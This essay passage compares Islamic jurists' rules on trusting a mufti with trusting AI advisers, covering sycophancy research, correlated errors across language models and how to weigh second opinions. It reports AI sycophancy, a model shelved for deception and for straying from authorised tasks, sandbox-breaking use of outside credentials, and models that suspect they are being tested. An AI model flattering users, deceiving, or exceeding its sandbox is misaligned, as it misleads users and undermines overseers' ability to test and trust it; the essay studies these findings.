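Islamic jurists require probity (*'adala*) as well as learning. Fadel notes in *Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity* that a man without probity can strictly speaking be a mujtahid, but that his fatwas are not valid. Other people are not permitted to rely on a learned man of bad character, even if he works out the law correctly.

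In *Following a Jurist (Taqlīd)*, Sistani defines an upright person as one who does what the law requires of him and avoids what it forbids. Nobody can observe all of that, so Sistani accepts an outward sign. The man should appear good enough that his neighbours, associates and other local people would vouch for him if asked. Applying this test takes no legal training, unlike Sistani's tests of learning, which depend mostly on other scholars.

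Bad character can affect a ruling even if the jurist never lies. A lecture published by Iqra Online argues that jurists' inclinations shape their conclusions. A jurist who wants to free people from a duty has a motive to reexamine the ruling, and may change it if the evidence leaves him room. The lecturer therefore considers piety as important as learning, though he admits that even the most pious jurist has such inclinations. More learning would not remove them either. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

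### Answers that depend on who is asking

Students of Malik, who founded another of the four Sunni schools, passed on conflicting versions of his opinions, so a jurist of his school could often choose between them. According to the eleventh-century Maliki jurist al-Baji, one of his colleagues used to say that if a friend had a case in court, friendship obliged him to answer with whichever version suited the friend.

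Al-Baji also heard from a man he trusted that several respected jurists had given fatwas against him in a case while he was away. When he returned and asked, they said they hadn't known the case was his, and gave new fatwas in his favour. Al-Baji commented that Muslims agree this is forbidden.

The story survives through Ibn al-Salah, who disliked the jurists' freedom to choose between opinions. Fadel calls it a caricature of those who defended that freedom, since they had said that the choice must not be arbitrary or self-interested. But the story describes dishonesty that is hard to detect. Each fatwa could rest on a genuine report of Malik's view, so anyone who saw only one would have found nothing wrong, and the man found out because he saw both.

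The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi similarly warned that when a question has both a strict and a lenient answer, a mufti should not give the public the strict one and rulers the lenient one. He called this close to wickedness and treachery, and a sign that the mufti wanted people's favour more than God's.

Later Maliki jurists took away the freedom to choose among doctrines. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam, in the fourteenth century, wanted each judge to keep to one doctrine, because people would suspect a judge who switched of favouring one side. According to Fadel, the jurists made this change because nobody had found an objective way to test whether a judge or mufti had chosen honestly. If a judge has to follow a known rule, other people can at least see when he departs from it.

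### Trust and probable belief

Islamic legal theorists say that a layperson needs *zann*, usually translated as probable belief, that a scholar is qualified. Fadel thinks "trust" is a better translation. Drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier, he describes trust as a relationship in which one person depends on another whose conduct she can't observe and can barely control. A layperson's judgement of a mufti stays provisional, unlike a court's final ruling on who owns a field, so his reputation is useful only if the public keeps monitoring him.

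A layperson can still estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, as the woman selling her flat did. But if she bases that estimate on past answers, she assumes that the adviser will treat her as it treated the people before her. Al-Baji's jurists may have answered hundreds of strangers correctly, but anyone in a dispute with the jurists' friend would have been misled by relying on that record.

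Fadel also has to explain how people who can't judge a ruling can judge the scholar who gives it. He answers that laypeople choosing between rulings on their own conduct will be tempted to pick the convenient one, whereas they have no such stake in whether a scholar is honest. This seems right if the scholar treats them neutrally, but it is much less convincing if the scholar flatters them.

### Experts with something to gain

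Goldman says that an expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to discover. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the novice should trust the other more. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who studied published research on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have paid for research on the more promising drugs, so the gap may not be due to bias alone, but it still gives readers a reason to check who funded a report.

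The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks Goldman and others may understate the problem. He considers cases where both sides know that the expert knows more, and where their interests differ enough to give the novice some reason to doubt the expert. For example, a doctor may want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was just bad luck. The doctor's greater knowledge makes her more likely to know the truth, but it also makes it harder for the patient to notice if she hides it. Credentials help very little here, because they are mainly evidence of what the doctor knows.

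Guerrero considers disclosure of interests necessary but often uninformative. Everyone already knows that a salesman wants to sell, and if all the experts in a field have the same interest, disclosing it doesn't help anyone choose between them. He sees more value in what he calls a record of epistemic integrity, which would list any faked data, selective quotation, refusals to share results, claims repeated after others had refuted them, and opinions given for pay.

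Another approach is to make the expert share the loss if she is wrong. Guerrero's example is a group of Chinese airline officials who had to make sure their company's computers would survive the date change at the start of 2000. They spent that midnight in the air. In such cases, he writes, "the dimension of trust drops out", since passengers only need to believe that the officials wanted to land safely. The method needs a result that outsiders can see, and it can backfire if the target is badly chosen. For example, executives whose pay depends on the share price have sometimes committed fraud to raise it.

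### Sycophancy

An AI system has no friends to favour, but it may tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Researchers measure it by keeping the facts the same and changing what the system is told about the user, much as al-Baji's acquaintance discovered his colleagues' favouritism.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) tested whether patients could pressure nine AI models into changing their diagnoses, using 1,391 medical cases. Each model read a description of symptoms and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient, played by another AI model, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right one.

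Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to free users, did better, accepting 10.7% and 15.7% of the plausible alternatives respectively. Sonnet never accepted an illness the researchers had made up. Luna did so 2.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, did so half the time.

Simulated patients who expressed doubt without naming an illness got the AI to change its leading diagnosis more often than most of those who named one. So a user who asks "are you sure?" to test an answer may learn little if the AI changes its answer.

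The patient with the two medicines could instead copy the researchers by asking her question in two separate conversations, once as someone who hopes to take the cold remedy and once as someone who would rather not. If the answers contradict each other, she should rely on neither. If they agree, her wishes probably didn't determine the answer, although it may still be wrong.

Users have a harder time noticing sycophancy in personal advice because they have no fact to look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of the online forum posts where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. These models date from the time of GPT-4o, so current ones may behave differently.

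The same researchers asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a non-sycophantic version, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a related experiment, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Someone who turns to AI for a neutral opinion may therefore be more easily swayed by flattery than someone who expects it.

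In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of one model that differed only in their standing instructions. They asked each version factual questions and pressed it to abandon its answers. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9%, the default version 59.6%, and the version told to agree with the user 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed contested policies with one of the versions or asked it for feedback on emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. They could not tell from their tasks how each version had done on the factual questions, so they were judging it by its manner, as laypeople often must, and not knowingly choosing errors.

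These results undermine Fadel's defence of lay monitoring when the adviser is an AI system. His defence assumes that people have no stake in how they judge the adviser, but an adviser that bends its answers towards the user's views also wins her good opinion. User satisfaction, however widespread, is therefore poor evidence of a chatbot's honesty if the chatbot has been agreeing with its users.

### What the company gains

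Developers can produce a sycophantic system without meaning to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to giving immediate "thumbs up" ratings too much weight in training.

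A sycophantic system can do serious harm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chatbot logs of psychologically harmed users. Because the researchers selected users who had already been harmed, we can't tell from their analysis how often sycophancy leads to harm.

A company that depends on returning customers has a reason to tolerate some sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the flattering version. It may have no reason to add more, because in Naveed and Fain's studies the versions told to be more agreeable were rated no higher than the default. But the default was already sycophantic, and making it less so would have risked lower ratings.

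Advertising gives the AI company another interest, which may conflict with the user's. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. As Guerrero's point about disclosure suggests, labelling solves only part of the problem. A user can learn from the label that a company paid for the box below the answer, but not whether the answer favours that company's products. Outsiders could check by asking the same questions before and after a company starts to advertise, and comparing how often the answers recommend its products.

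### Published rules and tests of behaviour

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) bases them on five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Such a document works like the known doctrine that later Maliki jurists imposed on judges. Outsiders can use it to learn what the company wants from its model and to point to answers that break the rules, but it doesn't show that the model follows those rules. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the failed update, OpenAI promised more safeguards for honesty and linked that promise to the Model Spec's section on avoiding sycophancy. The linked version is dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before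 the update, so the company apparently already had a rule against sycophancy when it released a model that broke it.

The 2026 revision dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, because OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but people outside the company can spot a broken rule more easily than a poor judgement, which is why the Maliki jurists moved from judgement towards rules.

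Tests of what models do are better evidence. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues its developer's intended aims, and some are designed to detect deception. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in such tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Giving up a release costs money, so the decision counts in favour of OpenAI's integrity. But the patient learns little from it about how honest the model on her phone is about medicines.

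Help Net Security (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This is a large improvement in keeping to limits, which is related to honesty but distinct from it. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its ordinary behaviour harder to predict.

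Al-Shatibi advised laypeople to prefer the scholar whose private conduct matched his public teaching. Testers of AI models would like to make the same comparison, but they rarely see a model that doesn't suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

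Suppose an institute ran 1,000 tests of such a model and found no deception. That would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of deception at about 0.3%. But only about 40 of the tests would show no sign that the model suspected it was being tested, and 40 tests without deception give an upper bound of about 7%. The model may be just as honest when it doesn't suspect a test, but those 40 tests are the only direct evidence of how it behaves then.

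### Whether anyone can trust a machine

A critic might accept all these tests but say that they measure reliability, and that trust requires more. A cook relies on her kitchen scales, but if they are wrong she has no reason to feel betrayed. A jurist has a character that restrains him when nobody is watching, and he must answer to God for what he tells people. On this view an AI system has no character and nobody can sensibly blame it, so users can rely on it but can't trust it.

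Blaming a chatbot would achieve nothing, as the critic says. But the patient cares about an adviser's integrity mainly because it makes the adviser likely to tell her the truth, even when another answer would please her or profit someone else. If something other than character made a chatbot just as likely to tell her the truth in those cases, she would have as good a reason to take its advice. People use a printed drug guide, which has no character, because they trust its editors.

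The guide gives every reader the same sentence, which an editor has approved, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user and may adapt it to what she seems to want. Jurists needed probity because they too could adapt their answers in this way. So even if a chatbot is only an instrument, its users need some substitute for probity.

The patient could trust the developer. Companies consist of people who can lie, keep promises and pay damages, so the critic's objection doesn't apply to them. For this trust to be reasonable, she would need evidence of the company's integrity, such as a record of publishing unfavourable test results and giving outside testers real access. Guerrero proposes that a neutral body run a public database of this kind of evidence about experts, and a similar database could cover AI developers. The patient would also need reason to think the company would lose money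 or reputation by misleading her. Finally, the company has to be able to control what its model tells people, and the GPT-4o update shows that good rules don't guarantee this.

The alternative is to rely on tests of how the system tends to answer across many situations. This requires no view about whether a machine can have a character. Testers would have to vary the things that might sway a dishonest adviser, such as what the user hopes to hear or whose product she is asking about, while keeping the facts the same. Al-Qarafi's warning suggests also testing whether the system gives a hospital's director more lenient answers than a porter. Testers would have to make the conversations look ordinary to the model and repeat them for each new version.

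The patient would be safest with both kinds of evidence. Outside tests can catch sycophancy that a well-meaning company has missed, and a company that would face consequences for misleading her has a reason to keep checking its model between tests.

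## What agreement among advisers proves

Suppose the patient asks a second chatbot, made by a different company, whether she can combine the two medicines, and it also says yes. That answer may be strong evidence that she can, or it may add nothing to the first, depending on how likely the second chatbot would be to make the same mistake as the first if the combination were dangerous.

### Goldman's guru

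Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing it from a thousand followers, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four got it from one source.

Goldman's argument uses the likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Let *H* be the claim and *X* the fact that the first adviser believes it. The ratio for the first adviser alone is

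P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not-*H*),

where the vertical bar means "given". If *Y* is the fact that a second adviser believes the claim too, the ratio for both together is

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not-*H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*)].

The second bracket gives what the second adviser adds, which is her chance of agreeing with the first adviser when he is right divided by her chance of agreeing when he is wrong. A devoted follower is certain to agree in both cases, so the bracket equals 1 and changes nothing. A less devoted follower who agrees 80% of the time, whether the first adviser is right or wrong, contributes 0.8 / 0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

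A second expert adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. She may reach her belief by a separate route, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or she may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections he missed, and find that those objections fail. In both cases she could have caught a mistake he had made.

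A novice can't decide which side to trust just by counting the experts on each, because she can't assume that every expert is reliable and independent. A small group of reliable and independent experts may outweigh a larger group. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, Goldman would not advise a novice to side with the creationists.

### Followers who choose their guru

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman relies on a principle that is "not in general true". Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute, explain his objection with a weather forecast. A newcomer to a city hears a meteorologist predict a cold day, and finds that sensible local people believe him. They have no evidence of their own about tomorrow's weather, but they know how his past forecasts turned out, so they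 can judge his reliability even if they would be poor forecasters themselves. Their agreement gives the newcomer a reason to trust the forecast more, even though none of them could have spotted an error in it.

Jennifer Lackey makes a similar objection about experts. She distinguishes people who repeat a source blindly from people who depend on it autonomously, meaning they assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare its claims with what they already believe. In Alves and Posselt's illustration, two food analysts test a pizza for gluten and reach opposite conclusions. A third analyst, who wasn't there, hears both and sides with the one she knows and trusts. Lackey thinks the third opinion carries some weight of its own, although it depends completely on a colleague's. A blind follower's opinion would carry none, but in her view someone that uncritical isn't the other experts'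 equal, so we can dismiss his opinion without a special rule about dependence.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett defends the rule with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If they all say a particular chicken is male, an outsider should be 90% confident that it is, the same as if only one of them had spoken, because the others were bound to give the same answer. Barnett concludes that one opinion depends completely on another if an outsider who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty.

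He also answers Lackey's example of the careful follower. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after considering whether she is good at logic. An outsider who didn't know what Chad had decided learns from the matching answers that he thinks Beth is good at logic, which is evidence for her answer. An outsider who already knew that Chad trusted her learns nothing from the match, and would have had just as much evidence if Chad had missed the exam.

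Goldman's formula still holds despite these objections, as long as the novice applies it to what she knows. The newcomer isn't sure that the meteorologist is any good. If he is bad at his job, his forecast is more likely to be wrong, and the locals are less likely to believe him. So from her point of view, the locals are less likely to agree with him if the forecast is false, as the formula requires. Coady and Lackey refute only the simpler rule that a follower's opinion never counts. It can be evidence that the guru is good, if the follower had some way of finding that out. Most chatbot users have no way of finding out how good the chatbot is on questions like the patient's.

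### Consensus and mass transmission

Islamic jurists have separate theories for agreement among scholars and agreement among witnesses. Agreement among scholars is *ijma'*, the consensus of the qualified jurists of an age on a ruling. Most Sunni theorists consider it binding and free of error, citing texts such as the Prophet's saying that his community will not agree on an error. This guarantee rests on revelation, not on how unlikely independent people are to make the same mistake, so it gives no reason to trust agreement among chatbots.

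The rules about whose agreement counts are more useful, because several deal with dependence. Most theorists count only mujtahids, so a thousand muqallids who repeat their teacher's ruling add nothing to it. Some theorists also accept a tacit consensus, in which a few jurists give a ruling and the rest don't object. Later writers credit al-Shafi'i with the reply that nobody may attribute a statement to a silent man. He may agree, but he may also be afraid or never have studied the question. Many modern Twelver jurists give a consensus no separate weight if they know which texts the earlier scholars relied on. Those scholars all drew on the same evidence, so the jurists examine the texts instead.

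*Tawatur* is the mass transmission of a report by so many narrators that they could not plausibly have colluded in a lie. Theorists held that such a report gives certainty, and that this is how people know about distant cities they have never visited. Al-Ghazali required the narrators to know what they report, not merely suppose it. If the people of Baghdad said they had taken a certain bird for a pigeon, he argued, nobody would know from this that it was one. The narrators' knowledge must also come from the senses, so even the whole of Baghdad could not establish by testimony that the world had a beginning. And there must be enough narrators at every stage, from the first witnesses to the last people to pass the report on.

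These conditions amount to a test of independence, because each rules out a way many people can make the same mistake. Requiring many people at every stage rules out the guru, whose story has only one source even if thousands repeat it. Requiring that reports rest on sense perception rules out a shared error of reasoning, like the one that could mislead all of Barnett's chicken-sexers at once. Requiring that collusion be implausible rules out witnesses who settled on a story together.

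Some theorists also wanted the narrators to come from different families, towns and religions. Al-Ghazali thought this unnecessary, because variety matters only by making collusion harder, and a large enough number of narrators already does that. He did not require the narrators to be upright or Muslim either, and accepted that people could learn of the Byzantine emperor's death from the Byzantines.

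Ten chatbots that all approve the patient's two medicines don't meet these conditions. None of them observed anyone taking the tablets, and they may all have learned from the same few documents. Their agreement can at most make the answer more likely.

### The value of a second yes

Suppose two advisers are each right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, whichever answer is correct, and the patient initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. After hearing one adviser's answer, she should be 90% confident that it is correct.

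If two advisers each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They agree on 82% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81 / 0.82). If the second adviser copies the first, they always agree and are right 90% of the time.

Suppose the second adviser repeats 60% of the first one's errors and is still right 90% of the time. Both are wrong on 6% of questions (0.6 × 10%). Each is wrong alone on another 4%, so both are right on 86%. When they agree, the answer is right with probability 0.86 / 0.92, or 93.5%. In Goldman's formula, the second yes multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.6, compared with 9 if the errors had been independent.

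| Share of the first adviser's errors that the second repeats | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 81% | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 82% | 2% | 16% | 97.6% |
| 40% | 84% | 4% | 12% | 95.5% |
| 60% | 86% | 6% | 8% | 93.5% |
| 100% (copying) | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90.0% |

At a given level of accuracy, the more often two advisers agree, the weaker the evidence each agreement gives that they are right.

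### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the largest measurement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

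This 60% measures something different from the 60% in the table. It leaves out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model repeats the first one's errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend when they compared each of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. If they are independent and each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The paper's measure of similarity therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and it treats two different wrong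 answers as a disagreement.

Part of this trend may come from the tests. Large multiple-choice tests usually contain a few questions whose official answer is wrong. The best models will tend to give the true answer to these, which is scored as a shared error. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five newer models on 500 everyday calculations. The results of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a correlation of 0.65 (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match). Gemini 2.5 Flash's results had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most of the others.

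*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. It concludes that asking all three models is barely more informative than asking one. But forecasting errors can match without a shared mistake. If two good forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are off by 70 percentage points, even if neither reasoned badly.

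*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that had to pick the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as those of different versions of Gemini (0.40), so using judges from different companies did almost nothing to reduce shared errors. When a leading model was paired with an open-weight model, one released for anyone to run, the correlation was only 0.07. The pattern was weaker on a second test, about safety, where the leading models were hardly more accurate than the open ones.

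If two advisers are each right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the second repeats about 48% of the first one's errors, and an answer they agree on is right with probability 94.7%. Agreement with a less accurate second adviser can be better evidence. If the second is right only 80% of the time but the correlation is 0.07, an answer they agree on is right with probability 96.2%. However, the patient then sees them disagree on 24% of questions instead of 10%.

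Asking many models would not fully solve her problem, because they are sometimes all wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 harder ones, about 3% in both cases. This was far more often than the correlations between pairs of models had predicted, even when the researchers kept only one model from each company. The wrong models may still give different answers to a multiple-choice question, which would warn her, but they would all give the same wrong answer to a yes/no question.

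### Why models share errors

Researchers have measured shared errors, but they are less able to explain them. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so if many web pages repeat a false claim about two drugs, rival models can all learn it. Chatbots that search the web may also retrieve the same page.

Developers also use similar methods. After allowing for other differences, Kim, Garg and colleagues found in their larger dataset that two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more often. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models given further training to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The team's early results suggest that changing the architecture alone may not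 make models much more diverse.

Some models are trained directly on the output of others. In 2025 DeepSeek released small models made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1. Such a model is partly a follower in Goldman's sense, whatever its name. Models trained on recent web pages may also learn from text that rival models generated.

Users can't always tell when two products are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

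In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) separate three reasons two sources may agree: they share evidence, they share a background, or one has told the other. They cite experiments in which laypeople failed to see that shared evidence makes a second report partly redundant, but seemed to judge the effect of a shared background better. The patient may therefore be wary when two chatbots from one company agree, but fail to notice when chatbots from rival companies have relied on the same web page.

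### Choosing a second opinion

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same chatbot again in a new conversation. This can expose guesses, but not errors that the model makes every time. Suppose a model always answers 85% of yes/no questions correctly, always gets 5% wrong, and guesses at random on the other 10%. It is right 90% of the time. If it gives the same answer twice, that answer has a 92.1% chance of being right. Five identical answers raise the chance to 94.1%, but no number of repetitions can raise it above 94.4%, because the model will repeat its fixed errors.

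Pilditch and colleagues describe a similar choice between measuring twice with one instrument and using a second instrument. Matching results from the first instrument show that it isn't just producing noise, which is useful if its user doubted it. Once she is confident of that, she usually learns more from a different instrument. Asking an AI the same question again is therefore most useful when the system is unfamiliar or the user suspects that the answer was a guess.

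A second model adds most if its errors differ from the first one's, and coming from a different company is weak evidence that they do. The patient would do better with a system that draws on different sources, such as a drug interaction checker that a pharmacists' body maintains. She should also ask the second system her original question, rather than show it the first answer and ask whether it is right. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

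A human second opinion adds most when the person has evidence that the chatbot lacked. The pharmacist can look at the patient's prescription record, ask about her kidneys and consult a reference work. If the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and her errors are independent of the chatbot's, the patient can be 98.8% confident in an answer they agree on. That figure may be too high, since the pharmacist and the chatbot may both have learned from the same outdated source.

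The pharmacist's agreement is much weaker evidence if she only reads the chatbot's answer and approves it than if she works out her own. Suppose she never rejects a right answer and catches half of the wrong ones. Her approval then raises the patient's confidence from 90% to 94.7%, about as much as agreement from a second leading model would. If she types the question into the same chatbot and reads out the reply, she adds no more than the patient would gain by asking it again. Dellsén notes that a doctor who gives a second opinion may have to set the first diagnosis aside and judge from the symptoms and test results alone. The patient can make this easier for the pharmacist by asking about the two medicines before mentioning the chatbot's answer.

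## Choosing when advisers disagree

Suppose the chatbot has told the patient that she can combine the two medicines, but her pharmacist tells her not to. This kind of disagreement changes the rules for a muqallid. According to Fadel, a layperson who knows several qualified jurists may ask any of them as long as he doesn't know that they disagree. Once he does, some theorists require *tarjih*, which for a layperson means deciding which scholar is better and following him. Others allow *takhyir*, the freedom to adopt any qualified scholar's opinion.

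Jurists who require tarjih ask the layperson to compare the scholars' learning and piety, not to judge their rulings. Al-Shatibi requires this because, in his view, a fatwa is to a layperson what a text of scripture is to a jurist, and a jurist who finds two texts in conflict may not simply act on the one he prefers (Rahman, *Imām al-Shāṭibī's Views on Divergences in Juristic Opinions*).

### Desire and hardship

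Al-Shatibi's main objection to free choice is moral. He thought God gave people the law so that their desires would no longer govern them. If one jurist forbids an act, another permits it, and a person may follow either, he has only his desires to choose by. Every disputed duty then becomes optional. Al-Shatibi complained that some jurists of his time already treated the existence of a dispute as proof that an act was allowed.

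Al-Ghazali had made a similar objection almost three centuries earlier, likening people with unlimited choice to wandering animals and children. He also feared that free choice would corrupt scholars, because a mujtahid could stop looking for the best opinion if any qualified one would do.

Neither man objected to a layperson who follows the only opinion he has heard. Al-Shatibi reasoned that such a person acts on someone's honest attempt to find out what God wants, while someone who picks the more convenient of two opinions acts on his own wishes.

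Al-Qarafi and his teacher 'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam (not the later Ibn 'Abd al-Salam, who wanted each judge to keep to one doctrine) took the other side. Al-Qarafi held that the law exists for people's benefit and does not impose hardship for its own sake, so disagreement among scholars gives laypeople some freedom to choose. But he said they may not combine opinions in a way that breaks a consensus, or follow an opinion so weak that a judge would overturn a ruling based on it. His example of a weak opinion was the Hanafi rule that gives neighbours first refusal when someone sells adjoining land. Hanafis considered this good law, so a layperson's freedom depends partly on which school's judges decide what is too weak.

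Scholars' positions in this dispute did not always follow from their positions in an older one, over whether every mujtahid is correct when they disagree or only one of them is. The theologian al-Baqillani thought that they were all correct and allowed free choice, which fits, since choosing freely among correct opinions should do no harm. But al-Ghazali also thought that every mujtahid was correct, and he required tarjih. Al-Amidi thought that only one could be correct, yet he allowed free choice because the Prophet's companions had agreed on it. He said that without their agreement, the case against free choice would be stronger.

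The patient has her own reason to follow al-Ghazali's rule, even though she doesn't need his moral discipline. Her wishes don't affect whether the medicines interact, so if she picks the answer she likes, she ignores whatever she knows about the advisers. The freedom al-Qarafi allows suits questions with several good answers, such as which of two routes to take on a walking holiday. His second limit also helps with medicines, because she can reject an answer from any adviser if it contradicts the leaflet in the box.

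### The better of two physicians

Al-Ghazali answers the objection that laypeople can't tell which scholar is better by comparing them to a father with a seriously ill child (translated by Ebrahim Moosa, in *Islamic Legal Thought*, Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky 2013). A father who isn't a physician is at fault if he treats the child by his own judgement and the child comes to harm, but not if he consults a physician. He is also at fault if two physicians disagree and he goes against the better one. He can find out which is better from what many people report, and from signs such as one physician deferring to the other.

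Most Shi'i jurists require laypeople to follow the most learned jurist, and Sistani applies this rule even to a follower who knows only vaguely that jurists differ. WikiShia's *Following the Most Learned* lists the arguments. The most learned jurist's ruling is more likely to match God's actual law, and sensible people in every specialised field turn to the best expert when experts disagree. A minority of jurists reply that the scriptural texts on taqlid don't mention this condition, that believers used to ask whichever scholar was available, and that finding the most learned is too hard for ordinary people. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Muhaqqiq al-Hilli required a person only to find the best jurist in his own area. The patient could likewise compare only the advisers she can consult.

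Even a small difference in accuracy matters once two advisers disagree. Suppose one answers yes/no questions correctly with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. Of the questions on which they disagree, the first is right on a share equal to

*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)].

If two advisers answer yes-or-no questions, one is right 95% of the time and the other 90%, and their errors are independent, the better one is right in 68% of their disagreements. If the weaker adviser instead shares 60% of the better one's errors, the figure rises to 78%, because the better one is then less often the only one who is wrong.

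Some Shi'i jurists say that a person must follow a scholar whom he only suspects of being the most learned. The formula supports them. If the patient thinks there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is the better of these two, and their errors are independent, she should be about 54% confident in its answer when they disagree. The advantage is slight, but she gives up nothing by using it.

Following the best adviser is less safe when several weaker ones disagree. If an adviser who is right 95% of the time says yes, and two who are each right 85% of the time say no, the yes has only a 37% chance of being correct if all their errors are independent. If one of the two copies the other, the chance is 77%. So following the best adviser against a majority makes sense mainly when the majority's opinions have a common source.

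### When neither adviser is better

Al-Juwayni compared a muqallid who can't tell which scholar is better to a man on a desert island who knows only the foundations of Islam. Such a muqallid has no duty to God on the disputed question, because he can't find out what that duty is. Al-Shatibi agreed, and compared the muqallid to people who lived before any revelation.

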